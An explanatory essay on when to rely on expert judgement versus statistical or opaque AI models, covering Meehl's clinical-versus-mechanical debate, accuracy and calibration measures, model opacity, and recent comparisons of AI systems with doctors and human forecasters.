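# Expert Judgement and Algorithmic Prediction: When to Rely on Opaque Models

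## Expert judgement, statistical rules and opaque models

People often use both experts and statistical models to judge whether a patient has a disease, whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, or whether an applicant will pass a course. When the two give different answers about the same person, someone has to decide which answer to act on. Researchers have studied that choice since the 1920s, at first by comparing psychiatrists and counsellors with simple formulas. Many of today's models make the choice harder because users cannot follow how the models produce their results.

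A case from breast cancer screening in Hungary illustrates this choice. Two radiologists read a woman's mammogram and found no sign of cancer. Software then circled several areas in red as possibly cancerous. Éva Ambrózay, a radiologist with more than twenty years of experience, studied the circles, said "This is something" and called the woman back for a biopsy. *Using AI to detect breast cancer that doctors miss* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported the case before the biopsy had taken place.

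The biopsy could show whether this woman had cancer, but Ambrózay had to choose before she knew the result, and one right or wrong call is weak evidence about whom to follow with the next patient. To choose well, she would need to know how often radiologists and the software each judge such images correctly, whether either had information that the other lacked, and how much harm a missed cancer and a needless biopsy each do. She might also want to know why the software marked those areas, though people disagree about how much that should matter if its record is good. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, argue that as such tools multiply, it becomes less clear what a physician should do in a "faultless conflict", where neither side has made an evident mistake.

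### Gathering information and combining it

Clinical judgement means combining the information about a case in one's head, without a fixed procedure. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes it as an impressionistic conclusion that a human judge reaches "(somehow)". The term comes from the clinic but covers judgements by any expert, including members of parole boards and admissions committees.

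Mechanical prediction means combining information by a rule that always gives the same answer for the same data. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a mechanical rule for parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists, who had access to the same facts, used clinical judgement, giving their own opinions of the prisoners' chances on parole.

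A mechanical rule need not involve statistics at all. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit that depends on hard thresholds of income and expenses. He reserves the word "actuarial" for rules that draw on how often things happened in the past, and he counts machine learning among them. Nor need a mechanical rule be simple. Grove and Meehl's category runs from a cut-off on a single measurement to artificial intelligence, provided that anyone who repeats the procedure gets exactly the same result. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random meets that condition only so far as its operators remove the randomness.)

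The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the comparison of the two methods a central question in his field, also distinguished between how data are gathered and how they are combined. Grove and Lloyd (2006), in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, call this distinction crucial. For example, Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 prognosis scale for electroshock therapy that had 30 items. Some were so interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, that only a psychiatrist steeped in the theory of the day could have rated them. A fixed set of weights then turned the ratings into a forecast. The opposite arrangement is just as common, as when a college counsellor reads a student's scores on a standard test and then forms an overall impression of how the student will do.

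The dispute over experts and formulas is about which should combine the data into a prediction. In Recht's account of Meehl's argument, a clinician may be indispensable for observing a patient's behaviour or facial expression and recording it in a form that a rule can use, and for answering questions that have no short list of possible answers. The comparison between clinician and rule applies only once the data are fixed and the possible outcomes are few, such as "will reoffend" and "will not".

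Technology has since shifted the boundary between the two tasks. The mammogram software analyzes the image directly, so no radiologist has to describe it first. But some information still reaches a model only if a person notices it and the model has an input for it. A patient's own account of an illness may meet neither condition.

### Predictions and decisions

A doctor and a model can give the same diagnosis but recommend different care. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) present a hypothetical example in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. PE-TER, a treatment recommendation system, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker,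 an experienced clinician, would give no drug and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners and a fear of bleeding.

Everyone in this case agrees that the clot is there. Parker and the system might even assign the same probabilities to the clot doing harm and to the drug causing a bleed. A prediction states how likely an outcome is, but a decision also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, and for whom. This is why Pozzi and colleagues hold that accuracy is a suitable measure for a system's diagnoses but less suitable for its treatment recommendations.

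### Measuring accuracy

The common measures of accuracy all come from counting. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a probability of having a disease, and a reliable test later shows who had it.

| Risk the model stated | Patients | Had the disease | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| 10% | 210 | 21 | 189 |
| 80% | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The *base rate* is the share of all patients who have the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on a cut-off, the stated risk at which the hospital calls a patient back. If the cut-off is 10%, the hospital calls back 300 people. *Sensitivity* is the share of sick patients it calls back, here 93 out of 100 (21 + 72), or 93%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients it does not call back, here 693 out of 900, or 77%. If the hospital calls back only the patients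 at 80%, sensitivity falls to 72% and specificity rises to 98%, although the model is the same. A single pair of figures therefore describes a model together with the cut-off someone chose for it.

A patient who has been called back is likely to ask how probable the disease now is, and neither figure gives that probability. With the lower cut-off, it is 93 out of 300, or 31%. It depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of 1,000 people were sick, the same sensitivity and specificity would lead the hospital to call back about 9 sick people and about 228 healthy ones, and each person called back would have about a 4% chance of having the disease.

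The base rate also makes the percentage of correct answers a misleading measure. A rule that declares every patient in the table healthy is right 900 times in 1,000 but finds nobody who is ill, while the model with the lower cut-off is right only 786 times. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) illustrates the problem with a constructed example of an AI system that checks clinical notes for safety. The system misses five unsafe notes and agrees with clinicians 90% of the time. With that same rate of agreement, its sensitivity could be 90% if there were 50 unsafe notes, or zero if those five were the only ones. The example also treats the clinicians' labels as the truth. Where no biopsy or later event can settle a case, sensitivity measures how much the system catches of what the chosen experts would have caught.

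*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated because the stated risk in each row equals the share of patients who had the disease. For example, exactly 10% of the patients given a risk of 10% had it. A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell patients apart. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for deciding whom to call back.

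Calibration is a property of groups, and some writers have doubted that it means anything for a single person. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport argued that if we knew all the causes, we could predict that person's conduct with certainty. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later replied to this kind of objection in medicine, writing that if every patient is unique, then a doctor's experience of earlier patients is no guide to treatment either.

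Calibration matters most when a prediction is used to make a decision. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is sick, *L* the harm of failing to call back a sick patient and *C* the harm of calling back a healthy one. Calling the patient back is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If missing the disease is 19 times as bad as a needless recall, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%, and the hospital should call back both of the higher groups. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and the hospital should call back only the patients at 80%. If the model had assigned the middle group a probability of 4% instead of 10%, it would still rank the patients in the same order, but a hospital with a cut-off of 5% would send all 210 patients in that group home, including the 21 who were ill.

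### Where opacity comes from

A model is opaque, or a "black box", when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) gives three possible reasons: a company or government conceals parts of the model, the user lacks the technical knowledge to understand it, or human reasoning cannot follow the mathematics. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box more narrowly, as a model that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. By her definition, a published formula that an expert could understand would not count, even if its user could not understand it.

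Even simple arithmetic can be opaque if it is kept secret. Suppose a company sold Burgess's count of 21 facts to a parole board without disclosing the list. The board would see only a score, although the whole method would fit on a page. Publishing the method would solve this problem completely. Publication might help less with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. According to Rudin, its calculation needs more than 130 factors, so a judge who had the formula might still struggle to see how they combine.

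A model can be opaque to a reader because the reader lacks technical knowledge. For example, a medical journal may print every coefficient of a logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. A statistician can follow it at once, while a surgeon may need to take a course or ask a colleague.

When a model is opaque because it is complex, neither publishing it nor training its readers is enough to make it understandable. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of calculation, and even developers who can see every number may be unable to explain, in terms a person could follow, why one image led to an alarm and another did not. A commercial product built on such a network can be opaque to a hospital for all three reasons at once, and disclosure would then remove only one of them. Because the obstacles vary with the reader, there may be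 "many Black Box Problems—one for every stakeholder," as the philosopher Carlos Zednik puts it in a phrase quoted by Hatherley and colleagues.

Experts are opaque as well. When Ambrózay says "This is something", she gives a conclusion, and nobody could tell from it which features of the image led her there. Recht treats clinicians' inability to explain such decisions cleanly as part of what clinical judgement is, and as the reason these decisions are hard to turn into an algorithm. Physicians speak of tacit knowledge or a trained gut feeling. Experts are seldom opaque because of secrecy, since most would gladly explain their reasoning if they could. Their opacity is closest to the kind caused by complexity, because the process is hidden from them too.

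Unlike an opaque model, an expert will usually give reasons when a colleague asks. But Hatherley and colleagues cite John Zerilli and co-authors, who observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and reasoning, and that their skill at inventing rationalisations afterwards hides these mistakes. A radiologist's stated reasons may be medically sound but still not accurately describe what made her stop at a particular part of the image.

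### Interpretable models, explanations and reliance

There are two quite different ways to try to make a model less opaque. One is to build an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. Rudin's example is a set of three if-then rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age and number of past crimes. She doubts that any single definition of interpretability will fit every field. For data in tables, a model's brevity is often a good guide to how interpretable it is, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Elsewhere it may help to require that the predicted risk never falls when a known risk factor increases, though a model that meets only this requirement is much less transparent than a short list of rules.

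The other way is to keep the opaque model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of its output that the model or another method produces afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues describe one method that shows the doctor a case as similar as possible to the patient's, and another that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. The red circles on the Hungarian mammogram resemble the highlighting, but they showed Ambrózay only where to look, and she had to judge for herself what about those areas had set off the alarm.

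An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the output, and it can match the outputs closely without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, but not race. In the data she has worked with, both are correlated with race. A second model that did use race could therefore reproduce many of the first model's predictions, but its explanation that a defendant is high-risk "because they are black" would be false as a description of the first model's calculation. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining a judgement, which means describing how someone or something arrived at it, from justifying it, which means showing why it is a good one. A perfectly faithful explanation may therefore show that a judgement was made for a bad reason.

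*Reliance* is acting on a model's output, while *trust* is an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. Ambrózay was sceptical of the software at first, but a sceptical doctor may still call patients back on its advice because the hospital requires it or because ignoring a warning seems riskier. Another doctor may think highly of the software but never find time to use it. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to examine decisions to see whether doctors rely on the software and whether they do so appropriately, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

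## How expert and statistical predictions compare in accuracy

Meehl argued that when an expert and a mechanical rule have the same data about a case, and only a few outcomes are possible, the rule is seldom less accurate than the expert and often more accurate. This claim is about averages over many cases, so one case in which a doctor was right and the rule was wrong does not refute it. It also does not establish how accurate either is, and on some questions both predict poorly.

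### The early studies

Burgess's parole study, the earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl, fits the claim. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner were favourable. At the extremes, one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. In the comparison with the prison psychiatrists, ten or more favourable facts counted as a prediction of success. The table gives the share of each kind of prediction that proved right, as Recht reports it.

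| Prediction | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Burgess's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will keep parole | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| Will violate parole | 30% | 51% | 51% |

The count did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction. The psychiatrists also had an easier task, because they called a sizeable fraction of the men uncertain, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone. Still, about half of the men predicted to fail by the count kept their parole, so a board that denied parole to all of them would have held many men needlessly.

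Later accounts of the study differ on some details. Recht describes 1,000 men and two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl describe 3,000 men from three prisons and three psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl also write that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success, which does not match the figures in the table. Neither account reports that a psychiatrist predicted violations better than the count.

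By 1954, when Meehl published his review, about 20 studies had compared expert and statistical predictions. In one of them, from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. The counsellors had test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about each student's home and hobbies, and an interview. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. It predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

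A 1941 scale for predicting how patients would respond to electroshock therapy was much more accurate than the psychiatric staff. It correctly classified 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the staff, and it was also more accurate in the other four outcome categories. Across all five categories, weighted by the number of patients in each, the scale was right for about 81% of patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%. The hospital's own therapy staff judged how each patient had fared, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score.

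Meehl counted one of the 20 or so studies he reviewed as favouring clinical judgement. That study's statistics turned out to be inflated, and Grove and Meehl treat it as a tie. By their count, the statistical method equalled or beat clinical judgement in every study.

### What the meta-analyses found

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis that converted the results of 136 studies of health and human behaviour to a common scale and pooled them. It found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate than clinical judgement on average. Mechanical prediction was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially less accurate in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis.

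These shares vary because a study often has no single result. The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, since one study might test several groups of experts against several formulas. Researchers have to decide how to combine a study's comparisons into one result and how large a difference counts as a clear win. Grove and Meehl, who described the same project in 1996, took the median difference within each study. This kept any one study from dominating. A 1965 study of a personality test, for example, tried so many formulas that it produced almost all of the apparent advantage of one type of formula over another.

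They then set the threshold for a clear win, "somewhat arbitrarily", at 0.1 on a transformed scale. This is the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60% in the middle of the scale, and between about 90% and 95% near the top. Recht's description of the threshold as roughly five percentage points therefore holds only for very high or very low hit rates. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of the 136 studies and the expert in 8, while the other 64 were too close to call. The formula's share is 47%, the top of the range for formulas, and the expert's is 6%, the bottom of the range for experts. Even the lowest figure for formulas, 33%, is twice the highest figure for experts.

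Grove and Meehl argue that when experts and formulas are about equally accurate, the result should count in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. Lower cost is a practical reason to use the formula, but it does not make the formula more accurate.

Grove and colleagues found the same advantage for statistical prediction across different tasks, types of judge and levels of experience. Experts did relatively worse when the data included an interview, which many professionals regard as their best source. Recht reports similar results from a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which covered 48 predictions and concentrated on statistical methods. In that analysis, 52% of the results favoured the statistical method, 10% favoured clinical judgement and 38% were comparable.

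It helps to look at individual cases, because an average over such different tasks does not show what would happen if a particular office switched to a formula. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. Single measures such as an applicant's grade average predicted success in graduate school better than the admissions committee did, although the committee had more information. A cut-off based on a formula would also have removed 55% of the applicants the committee considered and later rejected, without removing anyone it accepted.

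Robyn Dawes tested the cut-off again the next year, before the department adopted it. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed it, but he included some who had failed it and who seemed to have strengths that grades and test scores missed. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of those applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The cut-off would therefore have saved the committee work without changing its choices, but the test did not measure whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

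Statistical methods were also more accurate than experts in studies of lending and parole. Loan officers were given financial data on 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years. They identified the failures with 74% accuracy, compared with 82% for a statistical method. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers rated prisoners' prospects before release, and researchers followed the parolees for a year. The interviewers' ratings barely predicted who would fail on parole, with a correlation of at most 0.06. A formula based on type of offence, number of convictions and number of prison rule violations had a correlation of 0.22.

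The better method in the Pennsylvania study was still weak, since a correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the interviewers. The board followed their recommendation in all but one of 743 cases and refused parole in about 15%. Nobody could observe how the refused prisoners would have behaved, so any skill the interviewers had at spotting the very worst risks would not have appeared in the results.

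### Were the comparisons fair?

In most of the studies in the 136-study analysis, the experts had all of the formula's data and more, and in none did the formula have more data than the expert. A formula that is more accurate in those conditions is working with less information, which counts against many professionals' doubt that a formula can compete with someone who has met the person. If the expert is more accurate, either the extra information or a better way of combining the information could explain it.

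This ambiguity affects the medical studies in which doctors outperformed formulas. One compared doctors with APACHE-II, a score that estimates how likely intensive-care patients are to die, based on their chronic illnesses and measurements of their condition. The score was less accurate than a critical-care physician who had examined the patients, taken their histories and seen their laboratory results and X-rays. In another study, doctors who had seen the patients made better diagnoses than a formula that combined probabilities. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the doctors noticed valid signs that the formulas lacked, and that a formula given those signs might have done as well or better. They add that a newer version of the score, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than clinical judgement.

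That is a good defence of Meehl's claim, which is about combining the same data. But a hospital may not be able to give the doctor and the score the same data. Before the newer score existed, it had to choose between a doctor who had examined the patient and a score that left out the examination, and the doctor was more accurate.

Experts beat statistical methods in eight of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted. Grove and Meehl attribute these wins to chance and to the experts having extra information. They looked for a common feature that might point to a field where experts excel, and found none. Their explanation is plausible, since some results among 136 studies will be flukes. But it does not prove that all eight were flukes, and they could easily have missed a narrow field with only one or two studies.

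Neither experience nor years of education made much difference to how the judges in the 136 studies compared with the formula, so the results are probably not due to researchers choosing weak experts. The judges ranged from people with no experience to highly trained medical specialists, and some studies, including the one in Pennsylvania, tested professionals on decisions they were making as part of their jobs. These results are averages, so an exceptional person might still beat the formula. An employer who wanted to rely on such a person would have to find her first, and a record of her past predictions would be better evidence than her seniority.

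A formula can also look better than it is if researchers score it on the same cases that they used to build it. With enough facts and few enough people, some combination of facts will fit the outcomes by luck. If a formula uses *k* facts about *n* people, chance alone can be expected to explain about *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in the outcome. Six useless facts about 31 people would seem to explain 20% of it. A standard correction, where *R*² is the share of the variation that the formula appears to explain, is

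corrected *R*² = (*R*² − *k*/(*n* − 1)) / (1 − *k*/(*n* − 1)).

For three facts and about 630 parolees, roughly the number released in Pennsylvania, the chance share is less than half of one percent, so the correction would hardly change the result. Meehl's rule was that a formula must predict well on new cases, use equal weights not fitted to the data, or come from a sample large enough to make luck unimportant. Dawes and colleagues report that most researchers followed this rule or applied a correction. They also found that violations of his other rule, that experts and formulas should have the same information, were far more common and mostly favoured the experts.

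### Patient records and open questions

Meehl left open-ended questions, and any information a machine could not read, to clinicians. Language models can read and write ordinary text, so researchers can now compare experts and machines on some of that work too. Unlike Burgess's count, these models are opaque, and some of them also select what information to collect.

Dyke Ferber, Jakob Kather and colleagues in Germany built MIRA, a system based on language models. They recreated more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated hospital, with a second AI system playing each patient from the medical record. According to EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records*, MIRA and the physicians it was compared with had the same eleven tools, which let them question the patient, order tests and scans, prescribe drugs and admit the patient to hospital.

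MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8% of the 311 cases that it and the doctors both worked through, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Four experienced specialists reached 78.1%, and a mixed group of specialists and doctors in training reached 71.1%. MIRA's lead over the specialists is about 30 cases, which would count as a clear win by the threshold in Grove and Meehl. Its underlying models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were already out of date when the study appeared in *Nature* in June 2026.

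The study still does not test Meehl's claim, because MIRA and the doctors had the same tools but ended up with different data. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), the mathematician Wei Xing points out that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and that the additional information could itself explain its higher accuracy. MIRA's win is therefore as ambiguous as the doctors' win over APACHE-II, although in the older studies it was often the expert who had more data than the formula. A hospital might not care why MIRA was more accurate, but it would care about the cost of the extra tests and the false alarms they can produce.

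Xing also notes that conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis, account for most of MIRA's lead. MIRA diagnosed 98.6% of the appendicitis cases correctly but only 72.4% of the pneumonia cases. The gap between MIRA and the doctors was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are among the most common reasons for emergency department visits.

MIRA identified every patient who needed to be admitted, a sensitivity of 100%, but a system that admitted everybody would achieve the same. Reviewers who did not know whether a recommendation came from MIRA or a doctor found no dangerous drug interactions, but the team reported that MIRA recommended care that departed from best practice for a small share of patients.

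Simulated cases leave much untested. A patient simulated from a record can report only what the record contains, and the team acknowledges that its simulated patients may have given more orderly answers than real emergency patients do. The cases covered eight categories of disease, whereas a real emergency department also sees people with other illnesses or none. The diagnosis in the record served as the correct answer, so if the original hospital made a mistake, the correct diagnosis was marked wrong. The records came from a public dataset, and the language models may have been trained on parts of it. No patient received the treatment that MIRA chose, so nobody knows whether it would have helped.

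Google's AMIE is a system that manages patients over several visits. In a simulation with actors who communicated by text, reviewers rated its first-visit plans appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for primary care physicians. But Xing says that in an earlier study with real patients, doctors produced more practical and more cost-effective plans than AMIE.

Another simulation compared a language model with a much larger but less expert group of people. *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026) tested a model on four emergency scenarios that combined text, sound and images, and found that it could stabilise patients and solve complex cases. The comparison drew on more than 14,000 attempts by medical students, but included only one experienced clinician, an emergency physician.

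### Forecasting the news

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems because forecasters predict real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A model's training data cannot contain the winner of an election that hasn't happened. Earlier claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters rested on questions about past events, where information about the outcome can leak into the test. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust those claims.

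Metaculus, a company that runs forecasting tournaments, has compared automated forecasters, or bots, with a team of professionals since 2024. The professionals outscored the bots in all four quarterly comparisons up to the middle of 2025, and chance could easily explain the gap in only one of them. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by the middle of 2027. That spring, ten professionals competed with the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reported that the professionals still scored higher. The comparison favoured the bots, since a group picked for finishing at the top of a large field will include some that were lucky.

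On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Entrants predicted, for example, how much a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot.

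The win is evidence that AI can compete with skilled people on such questions, but it does not settle which is better. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and its questions look only about four months ahead. Points went to those who stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can check the news at all hours. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. His company's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Few human entrants would have done either, so here too the machine's advantage may come partly from gathering information.

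ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the best AI systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so current AI systems are compared with a human record that can no longer improve. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but its point about the comparison is sound.

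Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse, and none did reliably better after he allowed for the number tested. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest. Someone who copied the price would have done about as well as either of them, so their similar scores on these questions show little about how well they forecast without it.

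Most tournament questions are about what will happen, whereas Meehl's were about what would happen if someone took a certain action, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if the board released him. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones. Those systems are now about a year old, and the specialists interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* believed that newer ones had improved but still fell short of the best superforecasters on such questions. They were preparing a new test to measure the difference.

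## Why formulas usually predict better than experts

An expert who works from the same facts as a formula may predict less accurately because she judges the same case differently on different days, or because she gives some facts too much weight and others too little. Psychologists separated these two sources of error by building formulas that imitated individual experts, then checking whether each formula predicted better than the expert it imitated.

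### Inconsistent judgement

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, observed that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction change his judgement of the same facts. This variation, called noise, has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only make the clinician's predictions less accurate.

Goldberg wanted to remove the noise and keep the clinician's way of weighing the facts. In his method, known as bootstrapping, a clinician first rates many patients from their scores on the same set of tests. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce those ratings, and the resulting formula rates patients in the clinician's place. The method never uses the patients' true diagnoses. The formula has the advantage of applying the same weights every time, but it leaves out anything that a weighted sum cannot express, such as treating one high score as alarming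 only when another is low.

To find out which effect was larger, Goldberg used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Many psychologists believed this distinction depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

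The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses, and the typical imitation reached 0.31. The imitation was more accurate than the person for 25 of the 29 psychologists. (Grove and Meehl write that it was more accurate for every clinician, but that was true only among the 200 patients from one setting.) When Goldberg built the imitations from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat the psychologists in 79% of the comparisons.

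An equation from earlier research on judgement shows where the difference comes from:

expert's accuracy = *G* · *Rₑ* · *Rₛ* + *C* · √(1 − *Rₑ*²) · √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

imitation's accuracy = *G* · *Rₑ*

Here *Rₑ* measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and *Rₛ* measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the expert's ratings. *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* is the correlation between their errors, so it is above zero if the expert notices useful patterns that a weighted sum misses.

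For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *Rₑ* 0.46, *Rₛ* 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The imitation's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist's ratings depart from her own weights, which reduces this to 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24. Her ability to spot patterns adds about 0.05, less than the 0.07 she lost.

Psychologists may depart from a weighted sum consistently as well as randomly, by following a complicated pattern that doesn't help them predict. Dawes and colleagues report that across such studies, these consistent departures are unrelated to accuracy. In Goldberg's study they helped slightly, but not enough to make up for the psychologists' inconsistency.

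The gain from imitation is usually small, but Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that it should appear under almost any realistic conditions. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions.

Averaging several experts also reduces noise, because their random errors partly cancel out. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical imitation. An imitation of that average correlated 0.33, so apparently little noise was left to remove. But this averaging requires all 29 psychologists to rate every patient.

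### Poor weighting

Even a perfectly consistent expert can misjudge how much each fact matters. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Most evaluators would agree that a higher grade average can make up for a lower test score, but few know how widely each measure varies among applicants or how well it predicts success, so they cannot say how many test points a difference of 0.4 in grade average is worth.

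Experts can lose much of the useful information in their observations when they combine them into an overall judgement. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, rated nine features of each and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival, though modestly.

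Practice does not reliably make experts as accurate as formulas. Grove and Meehl report that judges who learned the right answer after each of 861 MMPI profiles still did not do nearly as well as a simple formula with equal weights.

Dawes calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best fit the outcomes, and "improper" otherwise. Models that imitate an expert or give every fact the same weight are improper. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also tested 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the direction of each weight, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in the five studies that Dawes summarises.

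| What was predicted | Judges | Imitations of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
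| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values of ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The second row shows the effect of each failing separately. Accuracy rises from 0.33 to 0.50 when a formula applies the judges' own weights consistently, and from 0.50 to 0.60 when equal weights replace theirs. In the fourth row, weighting accounts for most of the difference. That row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the admissions committee's score of 0.19 is based on only 23 students. Also, the judges of grades were graduate students rather than experienced admissions staff.

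In most of the studies, random weights did about as well as the imitations or better. Goldberg's result therefore does not show that experts had a good policy and carried it out badly, because a policy that does no better than random weights cannot be especially good. The experts contributed their knowledge of which facts to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Dawes thinks people are good at this but bad at combining the facts.

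People learned the value of each ellipse by guessing and then seeing the right answer. The experimenters made the values depend on products of size, shape and shade, which is a hard test for weighted sums because they cannot represent products. A sum with equal weights still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

### When equal weights work

To weight facts equally, one first puts them on a common scale, usually by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values vary. Otherwise a test score in the hundreds would outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4. One then reverses the sign of any fact that counts against the outcome and adds everything up.

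This works because quite different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose one formula counts grades twice as heavily as test scores and another does the opposite. If grades and test scores correlate at *r*, the two formulas' predictions correlate at (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*), which is 0.80 when grades and scores are uncorrelated and 0.93 when *r* is 0.5. Dawes describes the best weights as lying on a "flat maximum", where small changes to the weights hardly affect the formula's accuracy.

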